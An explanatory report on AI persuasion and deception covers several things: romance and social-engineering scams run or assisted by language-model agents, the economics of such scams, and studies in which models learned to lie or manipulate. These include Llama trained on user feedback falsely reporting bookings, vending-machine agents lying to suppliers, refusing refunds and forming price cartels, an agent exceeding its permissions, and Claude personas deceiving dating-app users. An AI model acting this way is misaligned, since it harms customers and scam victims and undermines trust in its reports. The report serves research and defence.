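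In the same experiments, people were poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. An operator who lets an agent invent facts may therefore lose little persuasive power.

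Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the advantage holds when people give away real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The sum at stake was very small and the charity was legitimate, but donations are better evidence of how people spend money than survey answers are.

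Most of the effect on opinions faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading protects people less against fraud, because a victim who changes their mind a month later has already paid.

### What personal data adds

A long conversation gives an agent personal information, but it isn't clear how much that helps it persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier results as conflicting. One group of researchers found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects, perhaps because the two groups personalised the messages in different ways.

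In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 participants asked a model for advice every day for five days. One version of the model remembered their earlier conversations, another used their answers to a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. If it leads people to reveal more, an agent could gather more useful information for manipulating them over time, but the study used ordinary advice sessions and did not test deception. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, links each conversation to the participant's personality and background, so researchers can study who is most receptive to persuasion.

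*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of personal data for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access, in face-to-face conversations. The system, SEAR, runs on augmented-reality glasses, which can record what the wearer sees and hears and display text in front of their eyes. It identifies the person opposite, builds a profile from their social media, and suggests things for the wearer to say. The wearer might be prompted to mention the person's recent graduation, then a favourite video game, and then to claim to have gone to the same university.

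In SEAR, a person wears the glasses and does the talking, so the agent does not act alone. Building a profile took 43 seconds on average, so the wearer had to wait before walking up to the target. After that, each suggestion took about three seconds, a delay the wearer could usually hide in a natural pause.

Sixty people took part in 180 conversations in places such as coffee shops. They rated their experience at 3.03 out of 5 for an ordinary conversation, 4.13 when the wearer had the glasses and a language model, and 4.73 with the full system, which also planned the conversation in stages. Afterwards, 93.3% said they would open a photo link from the other person, and 85% said they would answer a phone call.

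These figures overstate the danger. The percentages are based on what participants said they would do, since nobody sent them a malicious link or made a fraudulent call. Most people would probably say they'd answer a call from someone they had just enjoyed meeting. Bi and colleagues give no matching figures for people who had an ordinary conversation, so readers can't tell how much the system added. Participants also took turns as attacker and target, and many targets presumably knew what the glasses were for.

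Bi and colleagues also use different measures for trust before and after the conversation. They compare the 26.7% of people who gave the highest rating to their trust before the conversation with the 76.7% who, according to the text, gave either of the two highest ratings to their trust after it. Their chart puts the share giving one of the top two ratings at 55% before and 93% after, and the share giving the highest rating at 27% before and 37% after. Trust probably did rise, but participants gave both ratings in a survey after the conversation, when they knew how it had gone. The study shows that the equipment works, but it is weak evidence of how many people would be fooled.

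### What ethics rules keep researchers from measuring

Researchers can't ethically let an agent take someone's savings to test whether it could. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, as the reason they caused no real harm. Their participants could give up at most a bonus of a few dollars. But the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", which an ethical experiment can't produce.

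The rules also affect who takes part. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before the study. During it, software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and staff read the chats twice a day. A moderately serious alert would have paused both conversations, but none occurred. Insiders told the same researchers that scam workers, by contrast, look for lonely, responsive people and drop those who keep expressing doubts. An agent might therefore do better with a scammer's chosen targets than with the volunteers, and much worse with strangers picked at random.

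Another limit is that Gressel and colleagues stopped their experiment after seven days, partly to keep volunteers from becoming too attached, whereas romance scams can last for months. They also banned romance, links, pictures and calls. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent could keep up a false identity for three months or get past a request for a video call.

Consent changes the result in ways that are hard to estimate. The WhatsApp volunteers had agreed to talk to strangers, and Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. That knowledge could make people more guarded or reassure them that nothing bad will happen. The contact stage is especially difficult to study because asking people for consent to receive an unexpected message makes them expect it.

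Researchers can get round these limits by taking people out of the experiment, as Squire did. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated participants, partly so that they could let the model behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with people. When told to use manipulative tactics, the model did so in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones, so even the rate of manipulation measured in a simulation may not carry over to real people.

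Safety concerns also make the work harder to repeat. Gressel and colleagues didn't publish their agent's code or full instructions because criminals could use them, but verified researchers can request the code. For evidence of large losses over several months, researchers have to study scams that have already happened.

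## What criminals have done, and what it costs them

In most long scams that investigators have documented, a person still runs the conversation and uses a language model to help with the wording. A few operations have handed the conversation to an agent. The two kinds have different costs, though news reports tend to call both AI scams. To hold twice as many conversations, a syndicate needs more or faster workers if AI only helps them, but mostly more computing power if an agent writes and sends the messages.

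To tell whether a person or an AI agent is running a conversation, it helps to look at who sends the next message after the target replies. A scam worker who pastes the target's words into ChatGPT and copies the answer back is still running the conversation, even if ChatGPT writes every reply.

### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the WhatsApp experiment, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 about the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house their workers and often hold them by force. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

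The compounds are organised much like companies, with personnel departments, training courses and quotas. The researchers worked out the roles in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the contact and trust stages. The other 13% managed the operation, took the scam victims' money, laundered it and maintained the technology. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division.

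Much of the work was already close to mechanical. In the first few conversations, a worker had to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue, and if it did, the worker followed a script. "We just had to copy and paste", one Malaysian survivor said, although the training also covered how to give the target "emotional value".

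From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations, and 30 described instructions to reach it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. They used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described anything more automated, such as generated opening messages or small trials in which one worker used generated replies to run several chats at once.

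None of the insiders reported an agent running a whole scam, or even the whole trust stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for an API, a service that lets software send requests to a company's model and charges by the amount of text. In every account, senior specialists still handled the extraction stage. That stage is short, a mistake can waste weeks of work, and someone has to operate the fake trading platform and move the money while the victim is asking questions.

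These interviews are good evidence of what happened at the workers' desks, but they could easily miss an automated operation. Most interviewees were low-level workers, who wouldn't necessarily know what a syndicate's software team was testing. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and a scam run by agents has no trafficked workers for a charity to refer.

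### Scams in which AI helps a person

More recent cases mostly fit the insiders' description. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar. He played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to win each victim's affection. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

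According to records he smuggled out, Koorimannil targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. He used software built on American AI models. The investigation found that scammers used such tools, based chiefly on ChatGPT and Gemini, to work in dozens of languages and to monitor the workers. Buyers of the tools stole tens of millions of dollars in total, but nobody knows how much they would have stolen without the software.

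Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, demonstrated a similar product at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A worker loads the victim's profile and an invented persona, and the program drafts replies. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam.

*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a network that very likely operated from Cambodia, in or around the border city of Poipet. It combined romance, investment and gambling scams with a scheme in which workers posed as police and demanded fines. The network used ChatGPT to translate and write messages to targets and to produce images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some users also used it to record workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines,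 and to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. The network was still recruiting chatters, so it had not replaced them with AI.

OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars, which OpenAI couldn't verify. The company saw only what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, so the operation may have been larger.

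Criminals have also sold this help to one another. Anthropic reported in 2025 that someone had set up a Telegram bot for other scammers, who used it to write messages for dating apps but ran the scams themselves. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that two Ghanaian brothers and an American accomplice have admitted using AI-driven video to defraud people through dating apps. Their victims lived in 25 American states, Germany and Austria.

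### Agents that hold the conversation themselves

The clearest case of agents doing the talking is a network of fake dating apps run by a studio in China, which Anthropic described in September 2026. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Someone sending a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours would send 1,440 a day, so the studio would have needed about 117 people working every day to send as many.

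About three-quarters of the profiles that American users swiped through were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. The workers did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera, and made the whole app look authentic. They wrote little themselves. A smaller model from another provider suggested three replies, and when a worker tapped one, Claude was stopped from sending its own reply to the same person.

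The studio's other software showed users fake likes and profile visitors, played recorded video when no worker was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The personas moved each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

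The studio's way of making money suits an agent because users paid for the conversation itself. They had a quota of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins. An investment scam earns nothing from weeks of friendly conversation until a specialist persuades the victim to send money. The studio earned money while it was still building trust, so it needed no specialist. Anthropic gave no figure for what users spent. Individual losses were probably much smaller than in an investment scam, though a lonely person could keep paying for a long time.

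Businesses sold romantic conversation before language models existed. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reported on dating platforms that work with marketing firms. These firms employ "chat operators" to build up human models' profiles and translate their love notes in real time. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates. If such a business did want to deceive its customers, it would now need few people to do so, as the Chinese studio's apps show.

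Scammers can also use an agent for only the opening of a scam. In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case from February 2026, which involved the fake Indonesian dating service, the chatbot handled only the first conversation, before targets moved to Telegram. The case therefore falls between the dating apps and the Cambodian network. The scammers used an agent at the stage where they had the most people to talk to and the least to lose from a clumsy reply.

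### When a conversation pays

A scam conversation makes money on average if *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the amount a success brings in, and *c* is the cost of the conversation. The break-even chance of success is therefore *c*/*L*.

Suppose a compound spends $1,000 a month on a worker's food, housing, guards and equipment, and the worker takes 20 people through the trust stage in that time. Each conversation then costs $50. If a successful conversation brings in $5,000, the compound breaks even when 1% of them succeed. If an AI agent does the same work for $5 a conversation, the compound breaks even when 0.1% succeed.

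The amounts are invented, but $5,000 is a plausible loss. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 49,000 Americans told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) they had lost a total of $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, an average of about $26,500. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) puts the median loss in the FTC's data for the first nine months of 2025 at only about $2,050. A minority of very large losses raises the average, which helps explain why compounds ask about a target's job and investments so early.

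The table shows how many conversations a scammer can afford for each success.

| Cost of a conversation | If a success brings in $2,050 | If it brings in $5,000 | If it brings in $26,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 530 |
| $5 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| $0.50 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 53,000 |

A scammer's actual margin is smaller because money launderers take a share. People who report a loss to the FTC may have lost more or less than those who don't report one.

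Cutting the cost of a scam conversation by 90% doesn't produce ten times as many victims. Suppose 1,000 people answer a scammer's first message, each success still brings in $5,000, and some people are more likely to pay than others.

| People who answered | Chance that each one pays | Average takings per conversation | Worth pursuing at $50? | Worth pursuing at $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | $250 | Yes | Yes |
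| 250 | 0.5% | $25 | No | Yes |
| 700 | 0.05% | $2.50 | No | No |

When pursuing each person costs $50, the scammer pursues 50 people and robs an average of 2.5. At $5 each, it makes sense to pursue 300, but the average number of victims rises only to 3.75 because the extra 250 people are hard to fool. The scammer's profit rises from $10,000 to $17,250. Six times as many people spend weeks in a false relationship, but nearly all the additional ones lose no money, so loss statistics would not show most of the increase in deception.

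Reported losses are rising anyway. FTC data cited by Fortune show an increase of at least 14% in 2025, and KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports a 38% rise in romance-scam losses. Neither figure separates scams that used AI from those that didn't, so neither shows whether cheaper conversations are the reason.

### Why scammers turn sceptics away

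The calculation above assumes that the scammer knows each person's chance of paying. In practice scammers have to find out. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this problem to explain why scammers still claim to be a Nigerian prince who needs help moving a fortune. The story is so well known that a different one would presumably fool more people.

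Herley's answer was that a ridiculous story keeps away most of the people who would reply but never pay. An email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a conversation that somebody has to conduct, perhaps for weeks. That work is wasted on people who answer, ask questions and in the end don't pay. A ridiculous story brings in few replies, but a much larger share of the people who reply will go through with the payment.

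In Herley's model, a scammer makes a profit of *G* on each person who pays and loses *C* on each person who doesn't. If a share *d* of the people pursued will pay, pursuing them all is profitable when *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, or when *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). If each payer sends $5,000 and each conversation costs $50, *G* is $4,950, *C* is $50 and the threshold is 1%, the same as before.

Gressel and colleagues found that compounds instead filter people during the conversation, dropping those who seem poor, unresponsive or doubtful. A sceptic might pay after two months of reassurance, but that chance doesn't justify the worker's time.

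If *C* falls, the scammer has less reason to open with a ridiculous message. A plausible one attracts more replies from people who will never pay, but an agent can talk to them at little cost, and some of the other people it attracts will pay. Herley's model therefore predicts that cheap agents will lead to more believable scams aimed at more careful people. Spelling mistakes and absurd stories would become less useful as warning signs. The cases above don't test this prediction, since none of the investigators compared agents' opening messages with those of human workers.

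While people handle the extraction stage, a syndicate would still want its agent to weed out doubters before handing anyone over, as its workers do now. If one conversation in ten reaches a specialist whose time costs $100 per target, that adds an average of $10 to the cost of each conversation. Replacing the low-level worker with an agent then cuts the total from $60 to $15. This is a saving of 75%, compared with 90% on the low-level work alone, and two-thirds of the remaining cost is the specialist's time.

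### What an agent costs

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) directly estimates the cost of running a romance scam with an AI agent. The researchers built imitations of a dating site, a social network and a webmail service, filled them with invented people, and had agents attempt the scam from beginning to end. Models from the leading companies resisted, and very small models weren't capable enough. Mid-sized open-weight models could run the scam, and the researchers estimate that using them would cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour in a scam centre.

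EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a test of 19 models, each run ten times. A run counted as complete when the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Of the 190 runs, 21 got that far, all with open-weight models. The overall success rate of 11% matters little to a criminal, who would pick a model that works.

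Successful runs cost about $0.20 each in model use, and the average run cost about $0.30. If that average covers all 190 runs, the whole experiment cost about $57, or $2.70 per completed scam, which is still a small fraction of the $50 in the example above.

Insiders had told Gressel and colleagues the opposite, that trafficked workers were cheaper than AI. Both claims may have been right. The insiders, speaking in late 2024 and 2025, had commercial APIs in mind, whereas the savings in *Cheap Date?* come from models that anyone can download. They were also thinking of relationships that last for weeks, while the simulated people in the experiment were programmed to comply, so the agents didn't have to spend time winning them over.

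An agent's cost can grow faster than the length of its conversations. A language model has no memory between replies, so the software may send it the whole conversation again each time. Over ten messages, the model then processes 55 messages' worth of text (1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 10). Over 100 messages, it processes 5,050, or about 92 times as much. At worst, an agent that costs $0.30 for a short run would cost about $28 for one ten times longer, losing most of the saving over a $50 worker. Daily summaries, like those in the WhatsApp experiment, avoid most of this increase.

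Scammers also pay for more than the model. Insiders said that the identities behind fake profiles often cost $70 to $100. If a platform bans a profile after 100 conversations, the identity adds $0.70 to $1 to the cost of each one, more than the model does. One survivor had heard that a replica of a trading platform cost a little over $200, which the money taken from a single victim would cover many times over.

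The cost of human labour is harder to estimate. Syndicates pay their captives badly and charge them inflated prices for basic amenities. One insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". But syndicates also have to pay for dormitories, guards, recruiters and protection from the local authorities, and a police raid can close a compound. Gressel and colleagues expect such pressure to push syndicates towards AI agents, which don't need a compound. Syndicates were still building compounds in 2026, however. The investigation carried by ABC News found at least 25 new ones deep inside Myanmar, all built since a crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025. Their owners evidently expected to keep using human workers for some time.

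### Why the same companies' models refuse some scams and not others

*Cheap Date?* found the leading companies' models robust, but several other tests and cases show such models deceiving people for long periods. Claude and GPT-4o ran the WhatsApp agent, and Gressel and colleagues found that one added instruction stopped these models from admitting they were AI. Claude wrote more than two million messages for the dating apps. In Squire's furniture scam, OpenAI's GPT model never refused to play the seller and received the payment in 90 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received it in 78, and in 65 of those it had recognised that the arrangement might be a scam.

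The difference seems to come more from the tasks than from newer models being safer, since Squire's test is only a month older than *Cheap Date?*. Francis and colleagues' agents had to start a romance and then email the same person to request a bank transfer, as in a typical romance scam. The WhatsApp agent only had to be a good friend and recommend a harmless app. The dating-app personas' instructions resembled those for a companionship product, and the payments took place elsewhere in the app. Squire's seller asked for a delivery fee, as many honest sellers do.

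Refusals in these tests therefore appear to depend on how much of the fraud the model can see. Francis and colleagues also used one common setup for all 19 models and did not try to bypass safeguards, so their result describes what a criminal would encounter on a first try. The dating-app studio had gone well beyond a first try, giving separate tasks to models from several providers and using only people on live video. A syndicate that kept its human specialists for the extraction stage would have even less need for a model willing to ask for the money.

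Companies can still make their models harder to misuse. The Chinese studio had to get access through resellers and rotate between accounts, and it lost those accounts when Anthropic banned it and alerted the other providers. A scammer with an open-weight model has no such account to lose. But scammers using any model can still lose the dating profiles, phone numbers and bank accounts they need to reach targets and collect money.

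## When an agent with a lawful goal deceives unprompted

A company that uses an agent to sell laptops may not want to deceive its customers. But if the company tells the agent to maximise sales, ratings or profit, or trains it on one of these measures, any false statement that raises the measure counts as a success. Harm to the customer is ignored unless it lowers the measure later.

### When a false claim pays

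Suppose an agent sells refurbished laptops for a company that makes $100 on each. When the agent admits that the battery is two years old, 20 of every 100 customers buy. When it writes that the battery is new, 26 buy, so the false claim earns the company an extra $600 per 100 customers.

Some buyers will discover the truth and return the laptop. In this example, each return costs the seller $250, which is the lost $100 profit plus $150 in postage, handling and marketplace penalties.

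| Buyers who find out | Cost of returns | Profit with the false claim | Profit with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,600 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $325 | $2,275 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $1,300 | $1,300 | $2,000 |

The false claim stops being profitable when about 9% of buyers find out, because 9% of 26 buyers at $250 each comes to roughly $600. Fines would lower that threshold where the law holds the seller responsible for what its agent writes. The table omits any buyer who keeps the laptop and later spends $80 on a new battery.

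The seller may also score the agent too early. If the score is based on this week's sales and the returns arrive next month, a false claim that increases sales raises the score even if every buyer later finds out. Subtracting refunds from the score would fix that, but it would also give the agent a reason to refuse refunds. An agent that can tell which customers are likely to check its claims can make false ones only to the others.

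An agent can learn to deceive without ever reasoning about whether it will be caught. During training, a model produces many replies, and the training process makes the ones that score well more likely. If false claims score well, the model will make more of them. After training, a model can also reason its way to a lie if its instructions set a goal and lying is the easiest way to reach it.

### What models learn from approval and sales

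Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to please its users. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made the model more likely to write the kind of reply that earned a thumbs up, and the researchers repeated this in rounds until the ratings stopped improving. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations they tried, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

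In one situation, the model had to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the training still rewarded avoiding bad ratings, so the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

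In another situation, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them, and those users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

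These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. They found the same pattern in larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. The obvious weakness is that they designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They reply that these users need to resemble only a small minority of real people, since that was enough to produce the behaviour.

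El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition between sellers, election candidates and social media accounts. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

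The table gives the results for text feedback. The second column shows how far above 50% the trained model scored when simulated people compared it with the untrained one. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Gain over an even split | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
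| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Some of the false claims were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

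The paper's abstract makes the sales result sound stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. With only 1,024 test products, that rise could easily be chance. Qwen's rise on social media is too large to dismiss as chance, but Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate.

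Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation, so most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Deception was mostly a by-product, which suggests that a seller could remove it without losing many sales.

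### A year in the vending-machine business

Finished models can also deceive without further training. In the best-known early example, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to improve results. GPT-4 received a tip about a merger and often traded on it, despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. It was less likely to make the trade when the researchers raised the risk of being caught.

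That test covered one trade and the report that followed, whereas Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending-machine business, so an agent has time to make promises, break them and deal with the same people again. Each model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers by email and answers customers' complaints. Only the final bank balance counts towards the score. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

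Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models released by September, each of which ran the business alone six times. All three lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was processing, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

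In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It asked for a price of $1.00 and didn't get it, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competing supplier matched that price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told a different supplier that this wholesaler was already charging $2.45.

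The supplier in such an exchange can't easily check a rival's price, so the chance of being caught is close to zero, and the reward is large. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier it bought exclusively from them, although it had ordered from its competitors.

Refunds lower the final balance. Opus 4.6, which withheld a refund it had promised, listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year, according to Claude World. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 made no such false promises but ignored complaints from customers who deserved a refund. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds. Refusing a refund isn't necessarily deceptive, but it comes from the same instruction to maximise the balance, and it leaves the customer no better off than a broken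 promise would.

Grok 4.7 also wrote itself a policy, in its notes, of saying nothing when a supplier mistakenly sent the same goods twice. An agent consults its notes before later decisions, so it can repeat a single dishonest choice for the rest of the year.

Price agreements gave the models another opportunity to deceive. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, describes an Arena game in which the drinks cost every model $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to "management" and demanded a penalty. Management was an email address that replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never did.

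TechFeed cites a count in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned its agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while it and Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices.

The table compares five recent models. The balances are averages from six runs in which each model operated alone, but the descriptions of conduct also cover Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
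|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

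The most profitable model was honest, so a good score doesn't require lying. But this doesn't show that honesty is more profitable, since the models differ in many other ways and a lie might still have earned GPT-6 Astra a little more. Andon Labs hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without deception, which would show how deception affected profit.

Newer models are not consistently more honest. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 used no deceptive tactics that the company could find, though it still joined price cartels, less often than earlier versions. The model also earned less. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported deceptive negotiation again. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business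 simulations. GPT-6 Sol was the first of OpenAI's GPT models that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, although Astra, a larger model in the same family, had never lied.

### Thirteen advisers with a hidden goal

A vending-machine agent mostly deceives other businesses. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models manipulate people who ask for advice, such as a pensioner choosing an investment. It used 1,000 situations involving emotional support, purchases, life plans, public issues and decisions where the rules were unclear. Thirteen models each played the adviser in every situation, for four turns at a time. GPT-4o played the person seeking advice, then scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

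Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30. The differences among these four were not statistically significant, but each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models. The four were also among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was just as capable but had a lower manipulation score, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

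The ranking is limited evidence about unprompted deception because the researchers gave each adviser a "hidden KPI" (a target to meet), a description of the user's weaknesses and an instruction never to mention the target. Two of the three highest-scoring strategies consisted largely of hiding one's aims or pretending to be neutral, so the models earned points partly for following instructions. Outright fabrication scored below 1 out of 10 on average. The test is closer to the hidden-goal condition in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, where a model told not to deceive still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies.

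The judge was also inclined to find manipulation. Under its instructions, even one extra sympathetic sentence could count, and it was not to give a score of zero lightly. It could also read the adviser's private reasoning, which the user never saw. People's ratings of 1,680 of the same conversations had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, so the judge's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in theirs. The human raters also disagreed with one another, and some used almost the whole range while others stayed near the bottom. The order of the models may be roughly right, but a score of 30 has no clear meaning outside the test.

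Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when the manipulation score was higher, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance in one pass, and the simulated users were instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the adviser targeted a weakness.

When the researchers told DeepSeek V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to steer users towards a particular outcome raised both scores. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well users resisted. Operators can easily add a sentence about honesty, and it evidently helps with some models, although similar instructions didn't prevent false claims in *Moloch's Bargain*.

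### What developers found in their own tests

The safety results that developers publish when they release a model can conflict with outside tests. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Opus 5's overall score for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what its developer intended, was 2.3, better than Opus 4.8's. Five days later, Andon Labs published the Arena results, in which Opus 5 broke agreements and invented quotes. Opus 4.8 had been more honest than Opus 5 on Vending-Bench.

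Both results could be correct. A broad audit averages a model's behaviour over many situations, and in most of them the model has little to gain by lying, while Vending-Bench puts the model under one commercial pressure for a simulated year. A company that wants to use an agent for purchasing should pay more attention to tests like Vending-Bench.

OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which an agent facing a difficult or impossible task may exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures obedience to limits, not honesty, but the two are related because an agent that has overstepped its limits has a reason to conceal it.

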